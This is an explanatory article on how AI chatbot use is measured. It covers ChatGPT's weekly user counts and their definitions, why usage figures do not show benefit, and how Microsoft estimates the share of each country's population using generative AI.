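# How widely AI language models are used, and what usage figures say about their benefits

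## What a user count measures, and what a benefit is

More than a billion people now use an AI chatbot in an ordinary week. This figure measures reach, which is the number of people who use a product at all in a given period. It does not measure what any of them gained. Someone who typed one idle question and someone who used the chatbot all week to run a small business each add one to the total.

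A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. This training is enough for it to answer questions, draft letters and write code. A chatbot is a product through which people type or speak to such a model. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 1.2 billion.

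Companies often infer benefits directly from user counts. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presents charts of rising use by continent, language and gender as a picture of "how AI is benefiting a large swath of humanity". The charts plot users and messages, so inferring a benefit from them requires assumptions about what the messages were worth.

### Counting active users

An active user is an account or device that performed some minimum action in a product within a stated period. Daily, weekly and monthly active users are counted over one day, seven days and roughly thirty days. OpenAI counts people as weekly active users of ChatGPT if they sent at least one message in the past seven days.

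The time window used to count users can change how products compare. Suppose 100 people use Product A every day, 700 use Product B once a week, and 3,000 use Product C once in thirty days, with visits to B and C spread evenly over the days. Each product has 100 daily users, but over thirty days A has 100 users, B has 700, and C has 3,000.

| Product | Daily users | Weekly users | Monthly users | Uses in thirty days |
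|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3,000 |
| B | 100 | 700 | 700 | 3,000 |
| C | 100 | 700 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Each product has 100 users on any given day. B and C also have the same number of weekly users, 700, although B's users return every week and C's return only after a month. C has 3,000 monthly users, thirty times A's 100, although the two products handle the same traffic.

The monthly count can never fall below the weekly one, because everyone active in the week is also active in the month, and the gap widens when users come and go. Mobile Dev Memo, a publication about the app business, offers an outsider's guesses at why a company with such users might prefer to publish the weekly number. Revenue per user looks better when divided among fewer users, a smaller count leaves more visible room to grow, and the company can time a new release to bring lapsed users back within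 the short window.

The number of accounts also differs from the number of people. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, tries harder than most to count people. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, describes models that match accounts to individuals by device information, internet addresses and user names. The company calibrates these models against user surveys. It expects an error of about 3% in its daily figure, and estimates that under 5% of its daily "people" consist solely of accounts that break its rules, such as bots and spam. It also acknowledges that its measurements have sometimes exceeded outside estimates of how many people were online. An error of a few per cent in a count of a billion users would be tens of millions of people, but this is small compared with the uncertainty about what the uses are worth.

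### From uses to benefits

An accounting identity connects the two:

total benefit = users × uses per user × average net gain per use − costs that fall on others

The number of users measures reach, and the number of uses per user measures intensity. Intensity can also be measured in days, minutes or share of working hours. Net gain is what a user gets from a use, minus what the best alternative would have given. If each use of the three products above saves two minutes, each product saves its users 6,000 minutes (100 hours) a month, even though their monthly user counts range from 100 to 3,000.

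Usage data measure only the number of users and the uses per user. Even uses per user can be hard to interpret. OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, and had doubled the number of distinct kinds of task they had tried. The task figure is cumulative, so it cannot fall. The message figure leaves out everyone who sent nothing in the first 28 days, and OpenAI does not state whether people who quit later count as zeros in the average. A rising message count can also reflect poor answers, since a person who has to ask four times to get a usable answer adds four messages.

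Usage logs do not show a user's net gain, because that depends on what would have happened without the chatbot. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice her landlord must give her and gets an answer in one minute. The log would show the same message in each of the following cases. If a web search would have told her the same thing in four minutes, she gains three minutes, but not the value of knowing her rights, because she would have learned them anyway. If she cannot read the language in which her country publishes its laws and has nobody to ask, she gains the whole value of the answer. If the chatbot gives her the wrong notice period and a search would have given the right one, her net gain is negative.

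Economists build this comparison into their models. In *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026), a user who sends a query either engages with the answer on the screen or takes an "outside option", and her benefit comes from having that choice. The company's objective includes only its own payoff, while the social objective adds the user's benefit, so the best design for revenue may not be the best for welfare.

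Time saved is also an imperfect measure of the gain. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) notes that workers who finish sooner may go home earlier instead of producing more, in which case a real gain would not show up in output. It also considers the possibility that AI takes over the tasks people find fulfilling, which would make a saved hour worth less to them than it seems. Relatively few workers in the study reported clearly greater satisfaction when they considered time and tasks together.

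### What choosing to use something shows

There is a reasonable argument for inferring benefit from usage. People have other ways to spend their time, so those who freely use a product presumably expect it to make them better off. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour in this way revealed preferences. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) states the argument as a rule that a household adopts ChatGPT when the tool saves more time than it takes to learn and use. The time saved is roughly δ × z, where z is the time the household would have spent on the activity without the tool and δ is the proportional improvement in efficiency. If a household spends ten hours a month on online chores and the tool makes them 10% more efficient, it saves about one hour a month, and the household adopts the tool if learning and using it takes less time than that.

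Sceptics of user counts tend to give this argument too little weight. When very many people keep using something they don't have to use, the most likely explanation is that most of them get something out of it. Their use indicates that they expect to gain, but very little about how much, because households that would save a minute adopt the product as well as those that would save an hour. To estimate the size of the gain, researchers need further evidence, such as how much people would have to be paid to give the product up. They use this to estimate consumer surplus (what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay).

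In some conditions, a person's choice to use a product is weaker evidence that it helps rather than harms them. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from choices, from "normative preferences", which represent a person's actual interests. They identify situations that tend to make the two differ. Their evidence comes from retirement saving, and the mechanisms apply to chatbots to varying degrees.

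Habit and inertia are the best documented of these. At four companies that Beshears and colleagues describe, 25% to 43% of employees were in the retirement plan six months after being hired if they had to sign up for it, compared with 86% to 96% if the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. A chatbot that is switched on by default in a search page or office program can gain users in the same way, and some of them will be people who never got round to switching it off.

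A subtler problem is that people's preferences can reverse as a choice gets closer. Suppose writing an essay herself would take a student 4 units of effort and later give her 6 units of benefit from what she learned, and that she counts anything that is not immediate at half its value. A week ahead, both effort and benefit lie in the future, so she values the plan at −2 + 3 = 1 and intends to write the essay. On the night she has to write it, the effort is immediate, so the value falls to −4 + 3 = −1 and she has a chatbot write it instead. Usage data record her use of the chatbot but not her earlier preference for writing the essay herself.

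Mistaken beliefs about quality matter most where people get little feedback. In one survey, workers on average rated their own employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund, when it is actually riskier. After the bankruptcies of Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing wiped out retirement savings that employees had put into company stock, workers at other firms did little to reduce their own holdings. People learn much more from their own experience than from other people's. A programmer who asks a chatbot for code usually finds out fairly soon whether it runs, but someone who asks for pension advice may not learn whether it was good for twenty years, if ever. Repeated use is therefore better evidence of benefit in programming than in financial advice, even if the message counts are identical.

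Pressure to use AI also weakens the inference from use to benefit, because the choice is not entirely the user's own. An employee whose manager tracks AI use may open the tool to satisfy the manager. A job applicant may polish her letter with a chatbot only because she assumes other applicants do, even though she would prefer that nobody did.

Price is weaker evidence of benefit when a product is free. Someone who pays $20 a month out of her own pocket shows that she expects at least $20 worth of benefit, while a free user shows only that the chatbot seemed worth the time it took. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying subscribers, which Faisal calculates is roughly one in twelve weekly users. That total includes business plans, which employers choose and pay for, so the share of users who spend their own money is smaller. Most of the others use a free tier that OpenAI's *A milestone in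 expanding access to AI* describes as supported by advertising, so they give some of their attention in exchange. Free users may still gain a lot, but the price doesn't show how much.

A more radical doubt arises when products change what people want. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more an AI system can alter people's preferences, the less their engagement or purchases can show that they are better off. The argument is conceptual and isn't based on measurements. Advertising has raised the same difficulty for decades. Beshears and colleagues note that funds tracking the same American share index charge fees that differ by a factor of ten, partly because of marketing. How far the argument applies to chatbots depends on how much they shape their users' wants, which a user count does not measure.

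The argument from choice leaves out harm to third parties, because users weigh only what happens to themselves. A teacher who spends her evenings working out which essays a machine wrote is harmed by other people's use. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) describes a less obvious case, using a theoretical model in which heavy use of AI degrades the performance of later AI. Each person acts sensibly in using the tool, but the group can still end up worse off, especially on the tasks where human effort is most valuable. The result depends on the assumed degradation, and the model is deliberately simplified, but it shows that AI use can be universal, voluntary and sensible for each user and still do more harm than good overall.

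### Early users and later ones

People choose whether to take up a new product, and those who do so first are seldom typical of those who come later. Statisticians call this selection. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, used first names to show that early adopters of ChatGPT were disproportionately male. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reported that, in the same research, roughly 80% of weekly users in early 2023 had traditionally male names. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, 37% of users whose names could be classified had typically feminine names in January 2024, and 52% did in July 2025. Early users probably also differed in ways that first names don't reveal, such as occupation, curiosity and how much work they had that suited a chatbot.

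A gain found among early users may not apply to later ones. Suppose the first 100 users of a tool each save 60 minutes a month, and the next 100 each save 10. The average saving over all 200 is 35 minutes, but the marginal user, the one who joined most recently, saves 10. Multiplying the early users' 60 minutes by all 200 users gives 12,000 minutes a month, when the true total is 7,000.

Each new user does not necessarily add less benefit than the one before. Under the household adoption rule above, the last household to join would be the one for which the tool was only just worth the trouble. But people also join late because they lacked an internet connection, a product that handled their language well, or any news of it. Chatterji and colleagues found that adoption grew faster in lower-income countries, where a user may have fewer good alternatives and so more to gain from each use. Researchers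 have to measure which effect is larger.

### Isolating an effect

Selection also biases comparisons between users and non-users, which are the simplest way to measure a gain. If the most motivated workers adopt a chatbot first, they will outperform their colleagues whether or not it helps them.

A randomized trial deals with this by assigning the tool at random. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in keenness, skill and everything else, so the researcher can attribute any later difference between them to the tool, allowing for chance. People in the control group carry on with whatever they would otherwise have used, so the difference is a gain over the alternative, as the identity requires.

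Not everyone who gets a tool uses it. Suppose 1,000 workers get access, half of them use it, and all 1,000 together average 3 minutes less per task than the control group. Those 3 minutes are the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being offered the tool. If the offer changed nothing for the workers who ignored it, those who used it saved an average of 6 minutes per task. An employer deciding whether to buy licences for everybody needs the 3-minute figure, while a worker deciding whether to use the tool needs something closer to the 6-minute one.

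When researchers can't randomly assign people to use a tool, they often compare how users and a control group change over time. Suppose workers who adopted a chatbot went from closing 20 cases a week to 26, while similar workers without it went from 20 to 24 over the same months. Four of the six extra cases would probably have come anyway, so the estimated effect is two cases a week. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, so it fails if the adopters were already speeding up for some other reason.

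Both designs can also miss harm to other people, or even count it as a gain. If applicants with a chatbot win jobs that would otherwise have gone to applicants in the control group, the trial will show a large benefit from access, even though the same number of people were hired.

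## ChatGPT's weekly user count

OpenAI says more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. This is the most quoted usage figure for any AI product. The company calculates it from its own records, chooses when to announce it, and has left parts of its definition unclear.

### From 100 million to 1.2 billion

The first widely known figure came from analysts at the bank UBS, who used web-traffic data to estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. In November 2023, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. A weekly count is stricter because it leaves out anyone who did not use ChatGPT that week, so the matching figures do not mean that growth stopped for those ten months.

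OpenAI has continued to use the weekly measure since then. 문's *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (2026), an article for a Korean news site, dates the 200 million mark to August 2024. The count passed 400 million in February 2025. CNBC's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) covered the 700 million mark in August, and Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* covered the 800 million mark in October. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), dated 27 February, put the count at over 900 million.

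The Information reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had hoped to reach one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was about seven months late. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* attributes part of the delay to a backlash against GPT-5 in autumn 2025 and to stronger competition.

OpenAI changed how it described its one billion users several times within six weeks. On 31 July, its *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reported that "our models" had reached more than one billion "active users", without giving a period. TechSpot, in *OpenAI reaches one billion active users*, noted the omission and guessed that the figure was weekly. According to an AFP report on CTV News, it covered all of the company's interfaces, including the programming tool Codex. On 13 August OpenAI (2026) wrote of "our products" and "weekly active users", and on 31 August it applied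 the billion to ChatGPT itself. On 8 September Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, went back to "our products" in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026).

The change from products to ChatGPT probably matters little. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reported that OpenAI, at its developer conference on 29 September, announced more than 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT and more than 35 million for Codex and ChatGPT Work, its product for office tasks. Those 35 million are about 3% of the total, and many of them presumably use ordinary ChatGPT as well. Leaving out the period matters more, since a billion monthly users could mean far fewer weekly users.

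On 2 November Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, repeated the figure of 1.2 billion in an interview with the newsletter Big Technology. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports his remark that ChatGPT had gained 200 million users in two months. OpenAI had already announced 1.2 billion five weeks earlier, so most of that gain must have come before October. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the figure was still "over 1.2 billion" at a press briefing on 2 December.

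### Who counts as a user

OpenAI's clearest definition of a weekly user comes from Signals, a data series that its economists publish for researchers. The Signals charts of ChatGPT's growth have one figure a month, which counts people who used ChatGPT in the seven days before the month began. Someone who used it every day until 23 June and then stopped would be missing from the figure for 1 July. OpenAI also leaves out users under 18 and countries where ChatGPT does not operate. The series covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals usually manage themselves. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that leaving out company accounts and Codex probably understates business and technical use.

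Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure that the 1.2 billion follows the same rules. It may include teenagers and employees on company plans, whom Signals omits, as well as people who use ChatGPT without logging in. A footnote in *How People Use ChatGPT*, the study by OpenAI's researchers and academic economists, describes two ways of counting. As Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) explains, the researchers counted distinct login credentials for people who log in and cookies (small files that a website stores in a browser) for those who don't.

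Both methods can count one person more than once. A nurse who uses one ChatGPT account at home and another at work, and who also asks a question on her daughter's tablet without logging in, counts as three users that week. If she clears the tablet's cookies and asks another question, she counts as four. The researchers acknowledge that their total can therefore exceed the number of distinct people. Journalists often report users as people. For example, TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026) changed OpenAI's "active users" to "more than 1 billion people".

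If people average 1.05 counted identities each, 1.2 billion users are about 1.14 billion people. At 1.1 identities each, they are about 1.09 billion. The number of people would fall below a billion only if the average exceeded 1.2, for example if more than one person in five were counted twice. Double counting could therefore remove a hundred million people or more from the headline figure, but the total would probably still be very large. Shared accounts have the opposite effect, since a family of four with one login counts as a single user.

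Counting logged-out visitors could distort the growth rate more than the total. Radar Digital notes that it is unclear when OpenAI began to include them in its public figures. If the company added them partway through the series, the count would have jumped even if nobody new had started using ChatGPT. It is also unclear whether the 2025 method still applies. Meta publishes an error estimate for its own count of people, but there is no reliable public estimate of how many distinct people are behind OpenAI's 1.2 billion. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, and the accompanying disclosures may settle some of these points.

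### The dispute over weekly counts

Most large consumer apps report monthly users. In *The WAU effect*, published on Mobile Dev Memo, the analyst Eric Seufert writes that he knows of only one other consumer product of ChatGPT's size that publishes a weekly figure, Apple's App Store, which does so irregularly. He argues that the weekly count makes ChatGPT hard to compare with other products and can hide two weaknesses: churn, when users try the product, leave and have to be won back, and saturation, when few people are left who have not tried it.

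Seufert's argument about churn depends on how the two counts respond to returning users. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 weekly and 2,000 monthly users, and a new model brings 100 lapsed users back for a week. The weekly count rises by 10%. The monthly count rises by 5% if those 100 had last visited more than a month ago, but not at all if they had visited three weeks ago. A company that times its releases well can therefore show fast weekly growth while drawing on almost the same pool of people. Seufert compares this to a streaming service whose subscribers return only for a new series. The comparison is unflattering for a chatbot, because a new model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and most of the people it brings back pay nothing.

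The weekly count also has the advantage of being a stricter test of regular use. A person who tries ChatGPT once in a month appears in the monthly count but in only about one of the month's four weekly counts. Seufert does not call the weekly measure illegitimate.

Seufert suggests that one billion weekly users might imply two billion or more monthly ones. Even with two billion monthly users, about 70% of the people in the weekly count would be regulars, according to a rough estimate that assumes only two kinds of user: those who come every week and those who come on one random day in thirty. A once-a-month user then has a 7 in 30 chance of appearing in any given week. For the weekly count to be one billion and the monthly count two billion, there must be about 700 million weekly regulars and 1.3 billion once-a-month users, of whom about 300 million appear in a particular week. The split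 is rough because real users fall between the two kinds.

The actual ratio of monthly to weekly users is probably lower than two. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT's mobile app reached one billion monthly users in May 2026. OpenAI's weekly count across apps and the website was then between 900 million and one billion. For the monthly total to be near two billion, almost another billion people would have to use ChatGPT only through a web browser, which is possible but seems unlikely. Sensor Tower's figure is an outside estimate, so the ratio remains uncertain.

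Seufert's claim about saturation can be checked against the announcements. The table shows how many weekly users ChatGPT gained per month between announcements, with intervals rounded to whole months.

| Interval | Weekly users, start to end | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to August 2024 | 100 to 200 million | 11 million |
| August 2024 to February 2025 | 200 to 400 million | 33 million |
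| February to August 2025 | 400 to 700 million | 50 million |
| August to October 2025 | 700 to 800 million | 50 million |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 800 to 900 million | 20 million |
| February to July 2026 | 900 million to 1 billion | 20 million |
| July to September 2026 | 1 to 1.2 billion | 100 million |
| September to December 2026 | 1.2 billion, no new figure | not known |

The slowdown was visible in the weekly count, since dividing the gain by the time shows that growth fell by more than half after October 2025 and stayed low for ten months. The rise that followed fits Seufert's account of releases better, because it came while OpenAI was launching a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and the company has not announced a higher figure since. But the rise would also fit ordinary growth, and the last row could leave out a gain of any size up to the next round number.

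OpenAI's control over when it publishes seems to me a bigger problem than the length of the window.

A company that reports user counts only when they reach milestones can avoid reporting a decline. OpenAI could answer most of Seufert's objections by publishing daily, weekly and monthly counts on fixed dates. It already tracks at least the daily and weekly counts, since Friar (2026) wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that both had reached record highs.

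Revenue per user also depends on whether users are counted weekly or monthly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November. That is roughly $42 a year per weekly user. Other consumer apps report monthly users, and if ChatGPT had twice as many monthly users as weekly users, the figure would be $21 per monthly user.

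### How many users pay

OpenAI has begun to play down the weekly count. Constantin describes a memo of 3 December 2026 in which the company's president, Greg Brockman, told staff to put near-term revenue first. He called measures such as weekly users "proxy metrics" that "require a second step to turn into revenue". Showing that users benefit also takes more evidence than a user count, and payment provides some of it.

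The day before the memo, OpenAI announced that it had 100 million paying customers, including those on business plans. That was about 70% more than the roughly 59 million it had in February, when it listed 50 million consumer subscribers and, separately, 9 million paying business users. Several news reports said the number had doubled since February, but Kowalski (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*, and Faisal both note that the 50 million were consumer subscribers only. The paying share of weekly users rose from about 6.6% to about 8.3% over the same period.

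These shares are approximate. OpenAI has not said how the 100 million divides between individuals and businesses, or whether it includes education accounts. Reports variously describe the figure as plans, subscribers and paying weekly users, but a subscriber who did not open ChatGPT last week is not a weekly user. Double counting of logged-out visitors inflates the weekly total but not the number of payers, so the share of people who pay may be somewhat higher than 8.3%.

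### Why rival counts do not add up

Google and Meta publish monthly figures for their chatbots. CNBC reported that Google's Gemini app had more than 450 million monthly users in mid-2025, and PYMNTS put the figure at 950 million in July 2026. In May 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, claimed one billion monthly users for Meta AI, an assistant built into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had about two billion monthly users in mid-2025. People see these summaries because they searched for something, so this figure mostly measures how many people use Google Search.

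ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users and Gemini's 950 million monthly users sum to 2.15 billion, but people who use both are counted twice. If every Gemini user also used ChatGPT every week, the two products together would reach only 1.2 billion people. The overlap is probably large, since PYMNTS found that 83% of AI users had tried ChatGPT at least once.

Ranking AI assistants by number of users is nearly as hard, but ChatGPT and Gemini can be compared. In July 2026, ChatGPT had close to one billion weekly active users and Gemini had 950 million monthly active users. A product's monthly count can't be lower than its weekly count, so ChatGPT must have had more monthly users than Gemini, provided that both companies define "active" in a similar way. The same reasoning doesn't work for Meta AI, because a person can open it by tapping a button in an app they were already using.

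Comparisons with older products have the same problem. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares ChatGPT's pace with Facebook's eight and a half years, while the AFP report gives Facebook six. But the billion users Facebook announced in October 2012 were monthly users. Facebook would have taken longer to reach a billion weekly users, so ChatGPT's lead is larger than these headlines suggest.

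Some companies count activity instead of people. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT handled more than 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and Orland (2025), in *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, compared this with Google's 14 billion searches a day. Some messages, such as a request to shorten an email, have no equivalent in a search engine, so the ratio doesn't measure ChatGPT's share of searching. In a later interview summarized in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), Fry made a narrower comparison, putting ChatGPT's "search-like" queries at about 20% of Google's volume, though OpenAI decides which queries count as search-like.

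Token counts are an even less direct measure of how many people use AI models. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and AI companies use tokens to measure how much text their models process. OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion tokens a minute on its API, the service through which other companies' software sends requests to its models. That is about 260 trillion a month. One program that reads a 300-page contract may use 150,000 tokens, the same number as 300 people who each ask one question in a 500-token exchange.

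OpenAI's internal use shows how much token counts can differ from user counts. Codex accounts for 99.8% of the output tokens the company uses internally each week, so ordinary chat accounts for almost none of them. More tokens also don't necessarily mean better service. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* describes changes to the software around one model that raised its score on a set of reasoning puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used a sixth as many output tokens.

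### Whether people use it more over time

OpenAI reports that a user's daily messages rise 50% over their first six months, as evidence that usage per person is not falling while the number of users grows. It sampled 0.1% of accounts created between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026 and followed them until 31 May. For each account, it compared the messages sent in the latest 28 days with those sent in the first 28.

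Few of these accounts could have reached the six-month mark by the end of May. Only accounts opened before about the beginning of December can contribute to the six-month figure, which leaves roughly the first six and a half weeks of a 28-week sample. That is still probably tens of thousands of accounts, so the main concern is the narrow sign-up window rather than chance. The first month of these accounts fell between mid-October and late December and their sixth fell in spring, so a change in use could reflect the season. Young adults are heavy users of ChatGPT, and a student may send more messages before summer exams than over the winter holidays, however long she has had an account.

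OpenAI excluded banned users, under-18s and people who sent no messages in their first 28 days. The last exclusion probably lowers the measured growth, because people who signed up but started using ChatGPT only after a month would add to the later messages and not the earlier ones. It also means the finding covers only people who started using ChatGPT within 28 days of signing up.

OpenAI doesn't say how it counts people who quit, which matters much more. Suppose 100 new users each send one message a day, and 60 of them have stopped six months later. If OpenAI counts those 60 as zeros, a 50% rise in average messages per user means that the remaining 40 send 150 messages a day between them, so the group's total use has risen by 50%. If OpenAI averages only over the remaining users, a 50% rise means that the 40 send 60 messages a day between them, so the group's total use has fallen by 40%.

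The average can also rise because a small share of users send more messages. If 90 of the 100 users stay at one message a day and the other ten go from one to six, the average rises by 50%.

Friar says people use the technology more deeply as they gain confidence in it. Better models are another possible cause, and earlier data favour that explanation. Orland reports that messages per long-standing user rose from September to December 2024 and again from April to June 2025, both times as new models came out. Between those periods, and for three months after the second, their use was almost flat. If confidence were the main cause, their use should have kept rising between releases. Those users signed up earlier than the people in the 2026 sample, so the pattern may have changed since. But OpenAI also released new models during the six-month rise, so that rise isn't enough to tell the two causes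 apart.

OpenAI tends to drop the qualifications when it repeats the result. The June post listed the sample and its exclusions. A month later, *Building abundant intelligence* applied the 50% figure to "people" in general and described a doubling in the number of task categories tried as "twice as many kinds of work". The categories also cover personal use, and 72% of messages on individual plans in June 2025 were unrelated to work. In September, Friar restored some of the context by specifying that the result covered individual plans and was a comparison with the first month.

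## Microsoft's estimate of AI use in 147 economies

Microsoft estimates how many people in each country use any generative AI product, whereas OpenAI counts users of its own product. Microsoft bases its estimates on telemetry, the usage data that software automatically sends back to its maker. Its measure, the AI User Share, is the share of a country's people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. The latest world figure, for the second quarter of 2026, is 18.8%, or about one billion people. That is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's user count, because ChatGPT alone had close to one billion weekly users by July and hundreds of millions of people use other chatbots. Much of the difficulty comes from how Microsoft extrapolates from the computers it can observe to people whose use it can't observe.

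### From Windows computers to a whole population

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed the method at Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and describe it in *Measuring AI Diffusion*. An invented country of 50 million working-age people illustrates the steps.

Microsoft starts with Windows users who let their computers send it diagnostic data. It calculates the share of them who visited at least one of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and its own Copilot. It excludes anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity in a month, because people who barely use a Windows computer may use AI on another device and would lower the share. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), the 90 minutes cover all activity, not just AI use, and a single visit to one of the services is enough to count someone as an AI user.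 Suppose Microsoft has data on 1,000 people in a country, and 250 of them (25%) visited an AI service. If 200 of the 1,000 have less than 90 minutes of activity, and only 10 of those 200 visited an AI service, excluding them raises the share to 240 out of 800, or 30%.

Many people refuse to send diagnostic data, particularly in parts of Europe. Where the proportion who agree (the opt-in rate) is below the world average, Microsoft blends the country's figure with the world's:

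blended share = r × country's share + (1 − r) × world average

Here r is the country's opt-in rate divided by the average opt-in rate. If the invented country has half the average opt-in rate and the world average share is 15%, its 30% becomes 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 15% = 22.5%. Blending keeps a small, unrepresentative sample from producing an extreme estimate. However, it understates AI use in a country where use is high but people are cautious about privacy. A country's figure can also change when nothing in the country has changed. If the world average rose by two percentage points, the invented country's estimated share would rise by one.

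The next step allows for people who have no computer. Microsoft divides the number of active Windows devices by Windows' share of all PCs and tablets, which gives an estimate of the total number of devices. With 14 million Windows devices and a 70% share, the invented country has 20 million devices, or 40 for every 100 working-age people. Some countries have more than one device per person, so Microsoft rescales the ratio:

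device factor = 0.1 + 0.9 × (country's ratio − lowest ratio) ÷ (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio)

Nine countries in ten fall below the 90th-percentile ratio. If the lowest ratio in the world is 2 devices per 100 people and the 90th percentile is 102, the invented country's factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 38 ÷ 100 = 0.442. Multiplying 22.5% by 0.442 gives about 10%, the share of working-age people who use AI on a computer or tablet.

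With the constant of 0.1, the country in this example with 2 devices per 100 people would get a factor of 0.1, as if 10 people in 100 had one. Misra and colleagues included the constant because estimates for such countries would otherwise be unrealistically low. That may be right, but it means that estimates for the poorest countries depend heavily on a number the researchers chose.

Microsoft can learn little about phone use from Windows telemetry, so it assumes that AI use divides between phones and desktops in the same ratio as general web traffic. It takes each country's ratio from the analytics company StatCounter. If 10% of a country's working-age people use AI on a desktop, and the country has 1.2 times as much phone traffic as desktop traffic, Microsoft estimates that 12% use AI on a phone. Traffic is a rough guide to the number of people, since one person can generate a lot of it.

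Adding 10% and 12% would count people who use AI on both kinds of device twice. To remove the overlap, Microsoft assumes that desktop and phone use are statistically independent, so the share who do both is 10% × 12% = 1.2%. The final AI User Share is 10% + 12% − 1.2% = 20.8%, or 10.4 million people in a country of this size.

People who use AI on a desktop are probably much more likely than others to use it on a phone, but the independence assumption treats them as equally likely. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflates the result and expect the error to be slight, but it could be large. If every desktop user in the invented country also used AI on a phone, the total would be 12%. If nobody used AI on both, it would be 22%, the highest possible figure, and assuming independence gives an estimate close to that.

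The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption for the invented country | AI User Share |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's method | 20.8% |
| No blending with the world average | 27.1% |
| Half of desktop users also use AI on a phone | 17.0% |
| All desktop users also use AI on a phone | 12.0% |
| Twice as many people use AI on phones as web traffic implies | 31.6% |

Errors of this size matter less for trends if they stay the same from one period to the next, but the error from the phone assumption may not. Microsoft directly observes AI use only on desktops and tablets, so its estimate would hardly change if millions of people without a computer started using a chatbot app.

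Microsoft also lacks good data for some places. It can make separate estimates for only 111 of the 147 economies, and gives the other 36 a regional average. In the 2025 paper, Nigeria, the most populous country in Africa, has the same 8.71% estimate as Sierra Leone, Mali and Niger. Misra and colleagues warn that telemetry is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The list of 19 services also omits Doubao, a popular chatbot in China made by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance.

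Despite these weaknesses, Microsoft's measure covers poor countries, which many AI rankings leave out, and shows changes in use quickly. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable chatbot in January 2025, Misra and colleagues could track China's AI User Share as it rose from 8% to 20% within months, while the American share stayed at around 25%. An annual survey would have shown the change much later.

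### Which countries use AI most

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts worldwide AI use at 15.1% in the first half of 2025, 16.3% in the second half and 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft released the second-quarter figures on 21 September, and the Thai news site RYT9 lists the new top ten economies in *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลก…* (2026).

| AI User Share (%) | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
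|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1 | 16.3 | 17.8 | 18.8 |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4 | 64.0 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 58.6 | 60.9 | 63.4 | 64.3 |
| Ireland | 41.7 | 44.6 | 48.4 | 49.9 |
| France | 40.9 | 44.0 | 47.8 | 49.6 |
| Norway | 45.3 | 46.4 | 48.6 | 49.4 |
| South Korea | 25.9 | 30.7 | 37.1 | 40.6 |
| United States | 26.3 | 28.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

The world share rose by 1.2 points over half a year, then by 1.5 points and 1.0 point in the next two quarters, so growth slowed in the spring of 2026 but remained faster than in 2025. The second quarter of 2026 appears to be the latest that Microsoft has covered. *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (Nam, 2026), published in the Korea Herald on 12 November, still used that quarter's figures.

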